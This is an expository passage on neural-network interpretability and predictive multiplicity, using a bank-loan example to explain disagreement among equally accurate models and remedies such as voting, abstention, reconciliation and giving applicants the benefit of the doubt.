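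They also make an exception for models that are interpretable by design. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe one from the company Guide Labs, with 8 billion weights. They trained an added layer to represent labelled concepts whose contributions to each token's score can be added up. By the company's own tests, the model's average benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This design addresses prediction opacity, but it would not by itself let an engineer foresee how a training run will develop.

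### Whether interpretation needs training history

Naomi Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, argues that researchers are likely to misunderstand a trained network if they ignore how it developed. As an example, she says Europeans once believed that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was honoured to have such a guest and fed the chick out of hospitality. Darwin's work on evolution made it easier to see the bird as the victim of a parasite. Saphra thinks researchers who study only the final network risk a similar mistake, because they will find it hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

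Biderman and colleagues give an example from image classifiers. Some units respond to only one class, such as pictures of dogs, and researchers once hoped these units would show how a network classifies images. Later research found that the units harmed performance, and subsequent work found that they were left over from an early stage of training. A researcher who looked only at the finished network would find the units simple to label and could easily overrate their importance.

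Maps of important pixels and sparse autoencoder features can also look plausible on untrained networks with random initial weights, as the features did on the random copy of GPT-2 described earlier. Some of the structure in these explanations must therefore come from the input data, the architecture or the method, so finding such structure in a trained network doesn't show that training put it there.

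Studying training can also provide positive evidence. One group of researchers noticed that a language model suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before its grammar improved. They then changed when this representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement. Examining only the final weights could not have shown that order of events.

Training history is worth consulting as evidence about a mechanism, but a correct account of the mechanism doesn't have to include it. For example, the one-weight model's outputs can be calculated without knowing the order of its training examples. An analyst who claims that a unit helps to recognise dogs can switch it off in the finished network and see whether the network's answers about dogs get worse. She can also apply her method to a randomly initialised network to check whether it finds structure where there is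 none. Neither test requires her to know how her own network was trained.

Similarly, someone could remove cuckoo eggs from some nests and not others to find out whether the hosts raise more of their own chicks without them. This experiment would not require the theory of evolution, but explaining why cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests would.

Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining why a model gave a particular output is useful, for instance to companies that have to answer for their products. But they regard this kind of explanation as scientifically limited because it doesn't explain why the model developed that behaviour, and so offers little help in predicting or designing the next model. They don't think random training rules out a theory of why models develop the behaviours they do. Genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes, and both use statistics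 to make successful predictions.

The dispute is therefore mostly about which question matters more. The customer whose transfer the bank blocked needs to know what mechanism blocked it. Engineers who want the next network not to depend on the payee need to know what in training made this one depend on it.

### Six models against four

Suppose the bank also uses a neural network to decide on loans. It trains ten versions on the same records with different seeds, and all ten are equally accurate on past loans. For one applicant, six predict that she will default and four that she will repay. The bank happens to have deployed one of the six, so it refuses the loan.

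The analysts find that the deployed model rejected her application because her debts are large compared with her income. When they lower the debts and change nothing else, the model approves the application. The explanation is true no matter how many other models would have approved her.

But it doesn't tell her why the bank used this model. The bank can't point to accuracy, since the other nine models are just as accurate. The actual reason is that it trained the model with one seed and not another. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls such cases a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase from earlier work.

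Researchers call this disagreement among equally good models predictive multiplicity, and they call a set of such models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists several ways to measure the disagreement for one person. Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that conflict. Here the ten models form 45 pairs, of which 6 × 4 = 24 conflict, or 53 percent. Discrepancy is the share of models that conflict with a chosen reference model. It is 40 percent if the reference is the deployed model and 60 percent if it is one of the four that would approve her.

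The range of predicted probabilities shows how much the models disagree, which their votes alone do not. If the bank refuses anyone with a default probability above 0.5, ten models that give this applicant probabilities between 0.48 and 0.53 can split their votes even though they nearly agree about her risk. If the probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.9, the models have learned very different things about people like her.

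These figures don't measure whether a prediction is correct. As *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) notes, multiplicity concerns whether an equally valid model could have given another answer, and ten models can agree and all be wrong. Nor does a prediction of default by six models out of ten mean that the applicant has a 60 percent chance of defaulting, unless the bank has checked that such splits match how often borrowers default.

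The root of the problem is that a neural network usually has many good solutions, not that training is random. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) says that models trained on the same data can disagree if training is random and the set of possible models isn't convex. When a problem has a single best model, even random training reaches it if it runs long enough. With many good solutions, a deterministic procedure would only ensure that training returns the same one every time. If the bank had always used seed 42, it would have refused the applicant on every run but had no better reason for doing so.

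The bank could justify its choice by finding a relevant difference between the models. One might refuse fewer good borrowers, or never lower an applicant's score because her income is higher. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) suggests comparing only the models that meet requirements like these, to see how much arbitrariness remains. Requiring fairness between groups may not reduce that arbitrariness. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites research in which fairness requirements made decisions about individuals more arbitrary.

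### How often equally good models disagree

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* cites a rule of thumb that two networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. The rule follows if the share of models predicting an outcome matches how often that outcome occurs. Suppose 60 percent of models predict default for each applicant in a group, and 60 percent of those applicants do default. A randomly chosen model is then wrong about an applicant with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the same calculation gives the probability that two randomly chosen models disagree.

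The small image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained fit the rule well, with an error rate of about 10 percent and a disagreement rate of 10.5 to 10.7 percent. The ResNet-50 networks in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment did not fit it, because they were wrong on about 23 percent of pictures but disagreed on only about 15 percent, so they often made the same mistakes. Low disagreement between retrained models therefore does not prove high accuracy.

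These are averages for image datasets, so a lender would have to measure its own rate. The study of recidivism models, which predict whether someone will reoffend, found that multiplicity can be far milder than a worst-case analysis suggests. Many equally accurate models may exist, but if their predictions mostly agree, few people's results depend on which one is chosen. Even when the average rate of disagreement is low, results for people near the decision threshold can still depend on that choice.

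### Votes, abstentions and the benefit of the doubt

The bank could let several models vote, which would make the result depend less on the seeds, but a small ensemble still leaves a lot to chance. Suppose that 60 percent of the networks the procedure could produce would refuse the applicant. A single network then has a 40 percent chance of approving her. A majority of 11 independently trained networks would still approve her about 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 percent. The large ensemble makes her refusal repeatable, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the networks share, and the bank would have to explain the vote instead of a single model.

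Abstention leaves the disputed cases to a person. The bank might decide automatically only when at least eight of ten models agree, and send the six-to-four case to a loan officer. This makes the models' limits clearer, but it slows some decisions, and loan officers disagree too. Which cases go to an officer also depends on which ten models the bank trained. For the same applicant, another ten would agree by at least eight to two about 18 percent of the time, and the bank would then decide her case automatically. The bank should also check who gets sent for review, because noisier predictions for a small group could mean longer waits for its members.

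Another remedy, reconciliation, looks for groups of people for whom two models' predictions differ substantially, and adjusts the predictions to bring them closer. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* describes corrections that use held-out data and balance accuracy against agreement. For example, if one model gives self-employed applicants a much higher risk than the other, past loans to self-employed people may show which estimate is more accurate. That evidence provides a reason for the final prediction, which a bare majority does not. Reconciliation works less well for an applicant with few similar cases in the data.

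The study of recidivism models also proposes settling some close cases by principle, for instance by resolving ambiguity in the subject's favour. If equally good models disagree about whether a prisoner is high-risk, the authorities would treat him as low-risk. That fits institutions that already give people the benefit of the doubt. A lender loses money when a borrower defaults, so it would have to decide whether to do the same. If it does, the applicant approved by four models gets her loan, and the bank can give her a reason that doesn't depend on the seed.
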